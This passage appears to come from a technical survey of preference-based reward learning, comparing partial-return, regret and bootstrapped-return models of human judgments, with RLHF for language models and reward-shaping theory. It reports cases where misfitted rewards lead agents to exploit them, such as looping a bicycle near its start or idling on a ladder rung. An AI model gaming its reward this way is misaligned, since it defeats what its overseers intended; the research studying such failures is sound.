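The formula reached its largest audience through language models, where the sum is hard to notice. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave a language model an excerpt from a book and had it write continuations of 24 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person chose the best of four. The reward model gave each continuation a single score r, and the probability of choosing the first was

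P(1 is best) = exp r₁ / [exp r₁ + exp r₂ + exp r₃ + exp r₄]

For example, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first continuation has a 0.61 probability of being chosen. This is the same softmax rule, with more options and without the sum of rewards. Once the model had been tuned on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. For each pair, the model of preference was

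P(A over B) = logistic(r(prompt, A) − r(prompt, B))

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues treated each prompt as a complete episode, which ends once the language model has given an answer and received its score. An answer is then a one-step segment, and its partial return is a sum with one term. Partial return and regret agree in this case because the two answers in a comparison start from the same prompt, nothing follows either of them, and chance plays no part once the model has written the answer. One therefore cannot tell from the data whether the contractors judged by partial return or by regret.

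Dividing the answer into tokens would not change this, because the contractors compared complete answers and the rewards of all the tokens would add up to the full return. A single score can also reflect anything people care about, including things that no sum over words would capture, such as a contradiction between the first and last sentences. Only the choice rule remains from the original model.

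The success of language models trained this way therefore gives little evidence about summing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* makes the related point that single-step decisions effectively remove the differences between preference models, and predicts that the choice of model will matter more when training involves longer sequences of decisions. If people compared five-step excerpts from an assistant's attempts to repair a program, the sum would again have five terms, and an excerpt could stop with the program half repaired.

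### The formula in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work uses the summed form without comment. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) train robots to learn varied movements and use comparisons to steer them away from unsafe ones. On every step, the robot receives a reward for variety plus a multiple of the reward fitted to the comparisons. The two can be added because the formula gives each step its own reward. The paper takes the formula from earlier work and mostly simulates the comparison answers from a true reward function. *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing which clips to compare, likewise presents the sum as part of the standard set-up.

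*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also defines a trajectory's score as the sum of the rewards on its steps, but in its experiment the sum has only one term, as in the language-model work. Two raters judged which of two manoeuvres by a self-driving car was more ethical in an unavoidable collision, and the car made a single choice to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The trained car chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, which Mbrice and colleagues attribute to raters who rewarded self-sacrifice. That disagreement is about what the raters valued and would have arisen without any summing.

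Other methods keep the sum but use it differently. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, replace human raters with programmed tests of an agent's behaviour. One network learns a single score for a whole trajectory from comparisons based on the tests. A second network then learns step rewards by minimising

[score of the trajectory − sum of its step rewards]²

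In the 2017 method, one network both ranked the clips and divided the credit among their steps. Here the comparisons determine only the ranking, and the sum is used afterwards to produce rewards that an agent can learn from. The resulting agents matched or outperformed agents trained with hand-written rewards on a standard set of simulated robotics tasks. *OPRIDE* (2026) also learns a score for the whole trajectory, but does so to simplify the theory, and describes the Bradley–Terry model as the one most earlier work used.

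Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a discounted sum of rewards as the "classical" setting and then do without a reward model. They score a trajectory by how likely the agent's own policy was to choose its actions. The probability of a sequence of choices is a product, so its logarithm is a sum over steps:

score = Σ log(probability of the action in that state)

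The score is still a sum, but its terms now measure how strongly the policy favours each action, using the logarithm of that action's probability. For a policy that is optimal while keeping some randomness, this logarithm is proportional to the action value minus the state value, with both values adjusted for the randomness, so the score is closely related to negative regret.

Several recent papers acknowledge an alternative. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes both the partial-return and regret models. Papers that justify keeping the sum mostly give practical reasons. *SENIOR* (2025), which aims to learn more from each question, notes that fitting the reward becomes binary classification, a routine task in machine learning. The same would be true of regret, since the person still picks one of two clips. The sum's advantage is that the score comes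 directly from the reward network's outputs. Assmus and colleagues mention this advantage, and also that the sum divides a clip's score into step rewards, though their own model includes a form of action value.

The sum also needs no value function, but this advantage has shrunk. Contrastive preference learning starts from the regret model and fits a policy directly to the comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explains that this avoids re-estimating optimal values each time a fitted reward changes.

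*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* gives a different kind of reason, which Knox and colleagues had already worked out: even if people judge by regret, maximising the fitted reward still leads to optimal behaviour. This justifies using the formula even if it is wrong about how people judge, but only for the task they judged, as the maze with the moving exit illustrates. The paper nevertheless uses contrastive preference learning in its own method, because that removes the reinforcement learning stage.

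## A car about to hit a wall: clips judged without their start and end states

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with partial return using two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first clip, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the recording stops just before the crash. It has lost no reward yet, so the partial return is 0. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape, which loses it some reward. The partial-return model therefore predicts a preference for the first clip, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the second.

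For example, suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. A crash is unavoidable by the end of one clip, while a scrape is already the best possible outcome when the other clip begins.

| | Drives at the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V*(start) | 0 | −5 |
| V*(end) | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |

Chance plays no part here, so the identity from the first section reduces to partial return = V*(start) − V*(end) − regret. For the car that drives at the wall, this is 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. Its bad driving gives a regret of 100, but the difference between the start and end values adds 100 back because the crash is still ahead when the clip ends. For the car that escapes, the partial return is −5 − 0 − 0 = −5. Its driving was faultless, so the whole penalty comes from its starting position. The partial-return model therefore gives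 the crash-bound car a 0.99 probability of being preferred. If the clip had run a moment longer, it would have included the crash and the prediction would have reversed.

The other example in Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper is a grid in which every step before the goal has a reward of −1, like the maze in the first section. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but Knox and colleagues calculate a regret of 0 for the first and 4 for the second. If both clips start ten steps from the goal, they end at states with values of −8 and −12. The endpoint part of regret is therefore −2 for the first clip and +2 for the second. Omitting this part hides the difference in regret, as it did in the maze. The partial-return model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first clip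 a probability of 0.98. Longer clips of the same kind would still tie on partial return, even though the gap in regret grows by 2 with every step.

Knox and colleagues expect the two models to differ in competitive games such as chess, go and football, and in tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. In all of these, every step before the end earns the same reward, so the partial-return model predicts even odds for any two clips of equal length that stop before the end.

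But people will not answer at random. Suppose 90% of viewers prefer a football clip that ends with a striker alone in front of the goalkeeper to a clip of passing in midfield. To match this preference, the fitting procedure has to assign the first clip about 2.2 more total reward than the second, although neither contains a goal. The learned reward function therefore rewards being in front of the goalkeeper for its own sake.

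*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about unfinished answers from language models that reason in steps. Two fragments may have earned the same reward so far, but an evaluator who expects one to continue well will prefer it, while a more pessimistic evaluator may choose the other.

Comparing complete runs is one way to avoid the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated labels, because labels based on the partial returns of short clips would not match human judgments. The paper acknowledges this restriction as a limitation, and a remedy that kept the short clips would be more useful.

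### Adding a forecast to the sum

The main proposal of this kind comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They keep the sum and the logistic choice rule but add one term to the score:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(last state)

V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. Marklund and Van Roy allow it to be any function of the state, including a badly mistaken one. The learner fits two functions to the comparisons, one for reward and one for V, whereas the 2017 method fits only reward. Knox and colleagues had already tried a version in an appendix that used the optimal state value V* instead, and found that learning with regret did at least as well.

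With accurate forecasts, the new score ranks the clips correctly in both examples. The car heading for the wall scores 0 − 100 = −100, and the car that escapes scores −5. In the grid, the approaching agent scores −2 − 8 = −10 and the retreating agent scores −2 − 12 = −14. The gap of 4 is the same as under regret.

Bootstrapped return and regret can rank clips differently when the clips start in different states, because bootstrapped return does not subtract the value of the start state. A third clip might show a car on an empty road wasting fuel worth 1. Its bootstrapped return of −1 is better than the −5 of the perfectly handled escape because the car started somewhere safer, even though its regret is worse. People in Knox and colleagues' study fell between the two models, giving the start state some weight but less than the end state.

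Marklund and Van Roy use the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly to show how beliefs affect preferences. Trajectory A takes one step to the left edge of a grid, for a partial return of −1, and trajectory B takes two steps, for a partial return of −2. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, but someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

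For example, a row of eight squares has a treasure worth 10 in the eighth. The robot starts in the second square. A takes it to the first and B to the fourth.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, any belief | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped return, dead end on the left | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrapped return, grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 | 0.98 |

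Both people want the same thing, and they disagree only about how the grid works. The partial-return model has no place for that disagreement.

Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 robotics experiments as evidence that people look ahead, because the learned rewards seemed to reflect later reward. This evidence is weak, since the clearest case involved the scripted teacher, which only added up rewards. The chess and treasure examples are better evidence, though they rest on intuition.

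### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, a learner can separate what people want from what they expect, even when their choices mix the two. Their setting has no final step, so they describe what a person ultimately wants as a ranking of "lotteries" over endless futures. A lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

1. **Reward representation.** Some reward function ranks all lotteries as the person does. Lotteries with a higher average reward per step come first, and differences in total reward relative to that average settle ties.
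2. **Alignment.** The person has a picture of how things will continue, made up of a policy for the agent and rules for how the environment responds. The person prefers clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer the lottery that begins with A and continues according to this picture to the one that begins with B.

The second axiom allows the imagined future to be wrong, but requires that, in that future, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on the clip. A clip in which the robot falls into a pit and stays there forever would break this condition if the robot could otherwise have kept working.

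The theorem guarantees that some reward function and some V exist whose bootstrapped returns rank all clips as the person does. It also guarantees that, in any such pair, the reward function alone ranks the lotteries as the person does. A learner that finds a pair matching the person's choices can therefore discard V, along with any mistakes in it, and train an agent on the reward function.

The proof of the existence part begins with the reward function from the first axiom. In the person's imagined future, this reward has some average per step, which the condition on the long run makes the same after every clip. Because this average is constant, subtracting it from each step's reward does not change the ranking of endless futures. The subtraction leaves "relative rewards", whose expected total over the endless future is finite. This total is the sum of relative rewards inside the clip plus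 a remainder that depends only on the clip's last state, so it is a bootstrapped return.

It remains to show that two reward functions that fit the same choices can differ only in scale and by a constant. Marklund and Van Roy compare clips that all end in one particular state, so that V cancels and only rewards matter. Choices between one-step clips then identify the best and worst steps, and the proof rescales both candidate reward functions so that these steps are worth 1 and 0. Suppose the candidates disagree about another step, which is worth 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other. A clip that repeats this step 1,000 times is worth 600 under the first candidate and 400 under the second, while a clip made up of 500 best steps and 500 worst steps is worth 500 under both. The candidates therefore rank the two clips in opposite orders, so they cannot both match the same person's choices.

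This argument relies on the strong assumption that the person has a definite preference between any two sequences of steps, including very long ones and ones that could never happen. Marklund and Van Roy note that short clips can be enough if people follow the logistic choice rule, because how often they give each answer then indicates the size of the gap.

One experiment tested this with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed that it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. Each chose between clips of length 3 according to bootstrapped return, and the learner recovered the same reward function from either set of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, but the test was deliberately hard because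 the two clips in a pair never ended in the same state. Larger forecasts slowed learning, and pairs with a shared end state sped it up. The simulated people were programmed to choose by bootstrapped return, so the experiment shows that the method can work if real people choose this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

The learner also fitted a separate V for each person. If raters expect different things, one shared V would not describe them all, and the theorem covers only one person's preferences.

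### If people judge in some other way

Nobody knows in advance how a group of raters will judge, so it matters how badly each model of their judgments fails when it is wrong. Marklund and Van Roy consider the combinations of model and actual rater behaviour, assuming unlimited comparisons and an agent that knows how its environment behaves. The table shows whether they found that the learned reward is sure to lead to what the person wants.

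| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | no | yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped model can perfectly fit the choices of people who judge by partial return, because the bootstrapped return equals the partial return when V is 0 everywhere. A V of 0 can conflict with the second axiom, since it describes a person who acts as if nothing followed the clip. Marklund and Van Roy resolve this conflict by adding an imaginary state with no reward, which the person can picture the agent entering when the clip ends, so the theorem applies again.

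A learner that assumes partial return can infer the wrong rewards when people judge clips by bootstrapped return. Suppose two actions are available in the same state and earn rewards of 0 and 0.5. In one clip, the agent takes the action worth 0 and arrives in a state that the person values at 1. In the other, it takes the action worth 0.5 and arrives in a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the person chooses the first clip with probability 0.82. The learner can only explain this choice by the rewards within the clips, so if such pairs are common enough in the data, it infers that the action worth 0 earns more. This error occurs even if the person forecasts perfectly what follows each clip. It also depends on which pairs people saw, so two sets of honest answers from the same person can produce different rewards.

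In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine an extreme case of this error, in which rewards depend only on the state and people compare one-step clips that start in the same state. The starting state's reward is the same for both clips, so a person who judges by bootstrapped return chooses between them only by the value of their end states. A learner that assumes partial return then recovers the value function V, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of reward and value.

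Marklund and colleagues illustrate the harm with a three-state example. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, say 100, before returning to the common state. Suppose it has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. If it always moves on when it can, it averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, because that state leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while moving on averages about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. They prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

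Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and one trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An agent can reach the goal only once, but it collects reward for as long as it stands on the rung. Marklund and colleagues caution that a real learned reward is unlikely to be the exact mixture of reward and value that their theorem requires, so the ladder example illustrates the theorem more than it confirms it.

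This is a much worse outcome than the one Knox and colleagues found for people who judge by regret, where the fitted numbers still led to optimal behaviour. The outcomes differ because regret subtracts the value of the state in which each step starts, so the agent gains nothing by staying in a promising state, and every idle step there counts as a loss. Bootstrapped return lacks that subtraction, and a learner that mistakes value for reward credits the agent with that value again at each step. The partial-return formula can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how people judge.

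### Should the model include what people believe?

Marklund and Van Roy object to regret because it requires the person to be right about the environment and about the best way to act in it. If the robot's row of eight squares does not wrap around but the person thinks it does, the person chooses A, the step to the left edge, 98% of the time. On the real grid that step has a regret of 2, so a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct cannot explain the choices by the treasure alone. It infers a large reward on the left, and the trained agent pushes against the left wall. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can instead give the left edge a high V and leave the reward at the treasure.

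They add that people often want AI systems because they cannot work out the best decisions themselves. Knox and colleagues concede that their assumption is less plausible when the rater is less expert, and compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate near-optimal behaviour.

The objection applies only to what a learner should assume. If people do judge by regret and hold mistaken beliefs, all three models can fail, including the bootstrapped one, because the person's mistake is then part of every judgment about which action was best, and a separate term for the last state cannot remove it.

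Assuming that people judge by regret can also go wrong when they actually judge by partial return. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent in a good state, where staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. Someone who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers leaving. A learner that assumes regret infers that leaving is the better decision, and the agent ends up in the bad state. Similarly, Knox and colleagues found in 100 randomly generated grids that fitting a partial-return model to regret-based labels worked better than fitting a regret model to labels based on partial return.

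Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If raters prefer it because they assume perfect driving, but the trained car is clumsy, it may go over the edge. The paper therefore replaces optimal behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the rater expects from the agent. In its study with people, simple interventions that changed raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities also changed their preferences. The paper's ideal rater has accurate beliefs about what the agent can do after training, which is a demanding standard because the agent hasn't been trained yet.

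Assmus and colleagues ask less of the rater in their variant of bootstrapped return, where the rater only has to foresee how the policy shown in the clip would continue. Marklund and Van Roy's second axiom allows the person to imagine any policy continuing from the clip, good or bad, as long as they apply the same one to every clip.

Judging by partial return requires the least of the rater, who only has to judge what happened in the clip. The rater doesn't need to forecast what comes next, know the best strategy or have an opinion about the agent's abilities. If the two people in the treasure example judged by partial return, they would give the same answers despite disagreeing about the grid, and their mistakes about it could not affect the learned reward. This is a good reason to want people to judge this way, and it makes sense of the 2017 instruction to consider only events in the clip.

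Telling raters not to look ahead would make comparisons from the middle of a chess or football game uninformative, so raters would have to see the ends of games. They would also have to follow the instruction, which the contractors in the study by Ibarz and colleagues did not fully do.

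## Rewards that agree on the best behaviour but predict different comparisons

Many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, and someone who only wants a well-behaved agent can use any of them. Over a short clip, however, these functions can give different total rewards, depending on where the clip starts and ends. The partial-return model therefore predicts different answers from people depending on which reward function is assumed to be the true one.

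### The shaping theorem

Researchers first studied equivalent rewards as a way to speed up learning. An agent whose only reward lies at a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so a designer may add small rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a report by Randløv and Alstrøm on a simulated bicycle. Their agent received a reward for every move closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it kept riding in circles near its starting point. Klassen gives a simpler version in which every move has a reward of −1 and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip and does better by never reaching the goal.

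Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each move forward, it also falls by 3 with each move back. A round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. By the theorem, R and R′ have the same optimal policies, whatever the potential and however the environment responds to actions.

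The proof starts from the equation that links an action value to the values of the next state's actions:

Q*(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward R′, so Q* − Φ satisfies the equation that defines optimal action values under R′. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The value of any policy shifts in the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, and describes Φ(s) as a credit that every trajectory starting in s loses.

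With discounting, the theorem requires the potential to be bounded, which is automatic if there are finitely many states. Without discounting, Klassen requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state and that the potential there is 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping can change the optimal policy if episodes end in states with nonzero potentials. Suppose a room has two exits that are equally good under the original reward, and the potential is 10 at one and 0 at the other. Shaping then gives the agent 10 more reward for leaving by the first exit.

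Conversely, in discounted tasks, any change to the step rewards that preserves optimal policies whatever the environment and the original reward must be potential-based, apart from a change in the reward's scale or zero point (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case: the added rewards must sum to zero around any cycle, or the agent could gain reward by going round it repeatedly.

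### What shaping adds to a clip

Over a segment of n steps without discounting, the added terms are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The potentials in the middle cancel, as the state values did in the first section, so the sum "telescopes" to its two ends:

shaped partial return = partial return + Φ(end) − Φ(start)

With discounting, each step's terms are multiplied by that step's discount, and all but the first and last still cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the sum over n steps as γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start).

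For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of ten squares with the exit at one end and receives a reward of −1 per step. Two clips begin five squares from the exit. One shows two steps towards the exit, and the other shows two steps away from it. The table compares the original reward with two shaped versions, where "distance" is the number of steps to the exit.

| | No shaping | Φ = −distance | Φ = 2 × distance |
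|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step towards the exit | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for a step away | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Partial return, two steps towards | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Partial return, two steps away | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Predicted probability of preferring the clip towards the exit | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| Return of a full run straight to the exit | −5 | 0 | −15 |
| Return of a full run with one step away first | −7 | −2 | −17 |

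In all three cases, the best behaviour is to walk straight to the exit. This is least obvious with Φ = 2 × distance, where each step away from the exit gives a reward of +1. But each step back gives −3, and once the agent reaches the far wall, it can't get any further away and each push against the wall gives −1. An agent that never leaves therefore loses reward without limit, as it would without shaping. This result requires a finite corridor. In an endless one, the agent could earn +1 per step forever by walking away, but the theorem would not apply because the potential would be unbounded.

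The predicted preferences differ greatly. With Φ = 2 × distance, someone who followed the partial-return model would choose the clip towards the exit about once in 3,000 comparisons. More generally, with Φ = c × distance, the probability of that choice is logistic(−4c), which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on c.

An agent choosing an action compares options from the same state and counts all the reward that follows. Every option loses the same Φ(s), so the choice doesn't change. But two clips can start in different states and usually end in different ones, so their potentials don't cancel.

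### When complete runs remove the difference

Shaping does not, however, change the predicted preference between complete episodes that start in the same state. Their starting potentials are equal and their final potentials are 0, so shaping adds the same amount to both returns. In every column of the table, the direct run's return is 2 higher than that of the run with a detour, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the direct run with probability 0.88.

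Both conditions matter. Suppose people compare direct runs from three squares away and five squares away. Without shaping, the model gives the shorter run a 0.88 probability of being preferred. With Φ = −distance, both runs have a return of 0 and the probability is 0.5. With Φ = 2 × distance, the returns are −9 and −15, and the probability is 0.998.

In discounted tasks that never end, the weight of the final potential shrinks towards 0. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this to explain why shaping changes the returns of all policies by the same constant. If the task has a time limit, a small part of the final potential remains. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), discounting reduces the final potential to about 4% of its full weight by the limit of 324 steps. After a 25-step clip like those in the 2017 Atari experiments, a discount factor of 0.99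 would leave it at 78% of its full weight.

The same paper points out that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, works from single-step rewards and short sums, and never directly uses the return of the whole episode. Shaping can therefore alter how an agent learns even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. It can similarly alter the comparisons of a person who judges short clips by partial return, because the guarantee that the best policy stays the same applies only to long-run totals.

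### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much a learner could discover about the reward from unlimited data. For each kind of data, they looked for the changes to the reward function that would leave all the data unchanged, since no learner can detect such a change. Their analysis covers environments with finitely many states and a known discount factor below 1.

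| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips | rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | rewards for steps the agent can never reach; shaping with equal potential at every possible starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | rewards for steps that cannot happen; the overall scale; in some environments, much more |
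| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | at least the changes listed for noisy complete runs, and the overall scale |
| The set of optimal policies | any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |

"Noisy" here means that people follow the logistic rule exactly, with a known amount of randomness. The result for noisy clips is remarkably strong: the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. To prove it, Skalse and colleagues compare a clip of a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of 0. The probability P of choosing the step is then logistic(R), so

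R = ln [P / (1 − P)]

If people choose the step 88% of the time, its reward is 2.

It would be hard to ask a person whether one step of behaviour is better than no behaviour at all. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on very flexible comparisons, and leave limits on clip length to future work. If all clips have the same length, the learner cannot determine the reward's zero point, which matters in tasks that can end early. The result also depends on the exact form of the noise, because the learner can infer how far apart two clips are from people's mistakes only if it knows how the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap.

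The learner can compare every complete run with one reference run to work out all the returns up to a shared constant. Shaping with the same potential at every starting state changes only that constant, so the learner can't detect the shaping from these comparisons.

Noiseless comparisons determine less about the reward than noisy ones, because they show which clip is better but not by how much. Sometimes the order of the clips is enough to fix the relative sizes of the rewards. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent stays in one state and has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is worth the same as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. But if every clip contains at most one step with a non-zero reward, then rewards of 1 and 2 put all the clips in the same order as rewards of 1 and 1,000. When actions have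 uncertain outcomes, this difference can change which action is best.

Clip comparisons can still reveal shaping when the judge is noiseless. In the corridor, a noiseless judge declares a tie under the original reward. When the reward is shaped with Φ = −distance, the judge always chooses the clip that moves towards the exit, and with Φ = 2 × distance, the judge always chooses the other clip.

Optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward than comparisons of clips do. Even without shaping, changing the reward for a step away from the exit from −1 to −50 would not change the agent's best route. Comparisons would reveal the change, because two steps away from the exit would now total −100 instead of −2.

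Skalse and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who sometimes chooses a worse action, but less often the worse it is. The frequency of these mistakes shows how much worse each action is. The demonstrations still don't reveal shaping, because it changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. They also don't reveal any change that preserves each action's average reward over its possible next states. If an action leads equally often to two places, with rewards of 0 and 10, the demonstrations would be the same if those rewards were 105 and −95. Noisy comparisons of clips can distinguish these two cases, because each clip shows which place the agent reached.

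### More information, or one more thing to choose

These results can be read in favour of clip comparisons, because the comparisons carry more information about the reward than behaviour does. That information is useful if the agent later works in an environment that responds differently to its actions. In the example with two places, suppose the action now always leads to the second. The action earns 10 under the true reward, but a learner that had fitted −95 would avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data can't distinguish rewards that differ in this way, the learned average reward can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Noisy clip comparisons rule this out, provided that people follow the partial-return model.

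Detecting shaping is less useful. If the potential is 0 at the end states, the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies in the same order in every environment, so they lead to the same best behaviour. An agent therefore gains nothing from comparisons that distinguish the two rewards.

A designer who sets a reward of −1 per step usually means that the agent should get out quickly. A reward of 0 for approaching the exit and −2 for retreating expresses the same goal, and so does −3 for approaching and +1 for retreating. Anyone using the partial-return model to predict human choices has to pick one of these rewards, but the best behaviour is the same under all three, so it doesn't show which one underlies people's judgments.

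The result of testing the model therefore depends on which reward the researchers assume. Suppose people choose the clip that moves towards the exit 98% of the time. A researcher who assumes −1 per step would conclude that the model fails badly, because it predicted 50%. Another who assumes the version with Φ = −distance would find an almost perfect fit. For the test to be meaningful, researchers have to set the reward beforehand, for example by telling people how many points each event is worth.

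A defender of the partial-return assumption could define the true reward as whichever one makes the sums match people's choices. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to train an agent, since the fitted reward in the corridor would still lead it straight to the exit. But it makes the assumption much harder to refute. It also means that the reward behind people's choices may differ from the points in a game or the cost of a journey, even when those describe the goal correctly.

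Even this flexible version cannot fit every way of judging. Bootstrapped return, which Marklund and colleagues use as their model of choice, is an example. Writing the value of the last state as the starting value plus all the changes along the way gives

bootstrapped return = V(start) + Σ [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

The terms in the sum could serve as step rewards, but V(start) is left over. It cancels if the two clips being compared begin in the same state. Otherwise, step rewards generally cannot reproduce it.

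The argument that clip comparisons are a richer source of information depends on people following the partial-return model. Skalse and colleagues themselves doubt that real data will match the assumed process perfectly. Until someone has shown how people judge clips, it is better to treat the comparisons' sensitivity to shaping as a source of error than as extra information about the reward.

### Regret as a shaped partial return

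Using the optimal state value as the potential, Φ = V*, gives

shaped partial return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

By the identity in the first section, this equals luck minus regret. If every action has only one possible result, luck is 0, and

shaped partial return = −regret

In the corridor, V* equals minus the distance to the exit, so the middle column of the table contains the regret model's predictions. The model gives the clip towards the exit a probability of 0.98 because the two steps away from the exit have a total regret of 4.

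The regret model makes this prediction in all three columns. Shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same Φ(s), so the difference between them stays the same. With Φ = 2 × distance, for example, a state at distance d has a value of −3d. A step away earns 1 and leads to a state worth −3(d + 1), for a total of −3d − 2, so its regret is still 2. Rewards related by shaping always give the same regret, so the model predicts the same comparisons whichever of them is used. Under bootstrapped return with optimal values, the potential at the end of a clip cancels but the one at the start does not, so shaping leaves the prediction unchanged only for clips that start in the same state.

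A learner can't use regret-based comparisons to tell shaped rewards apart, but it can still find the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons generated by it determine the optimal policies. In their proof, regret has a minimum of 0, which only clips made up entirely of optimal actions reach, so the comparisons rank exactly these clips highest. Any action that appears in one of them is optimal in its state, and collecting all such actions gives the optimal policies. The proof uses only the order of the clips, so it works with or without noise.

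As explained earlier, if people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return learns the optimal advantage, up to a constant. This is the original reward shaped by V* if transitions are deterministic, and an average of such shaped rewards if they are random. The shaped reward of a single step is luck minus regret, and luck averages 0, so averaging over an action's possible results leaves its negative regret. Shaping preserves the optimal behaviour even if the transition probabilities later change, but the average may not, because it depends on the old probabilities.

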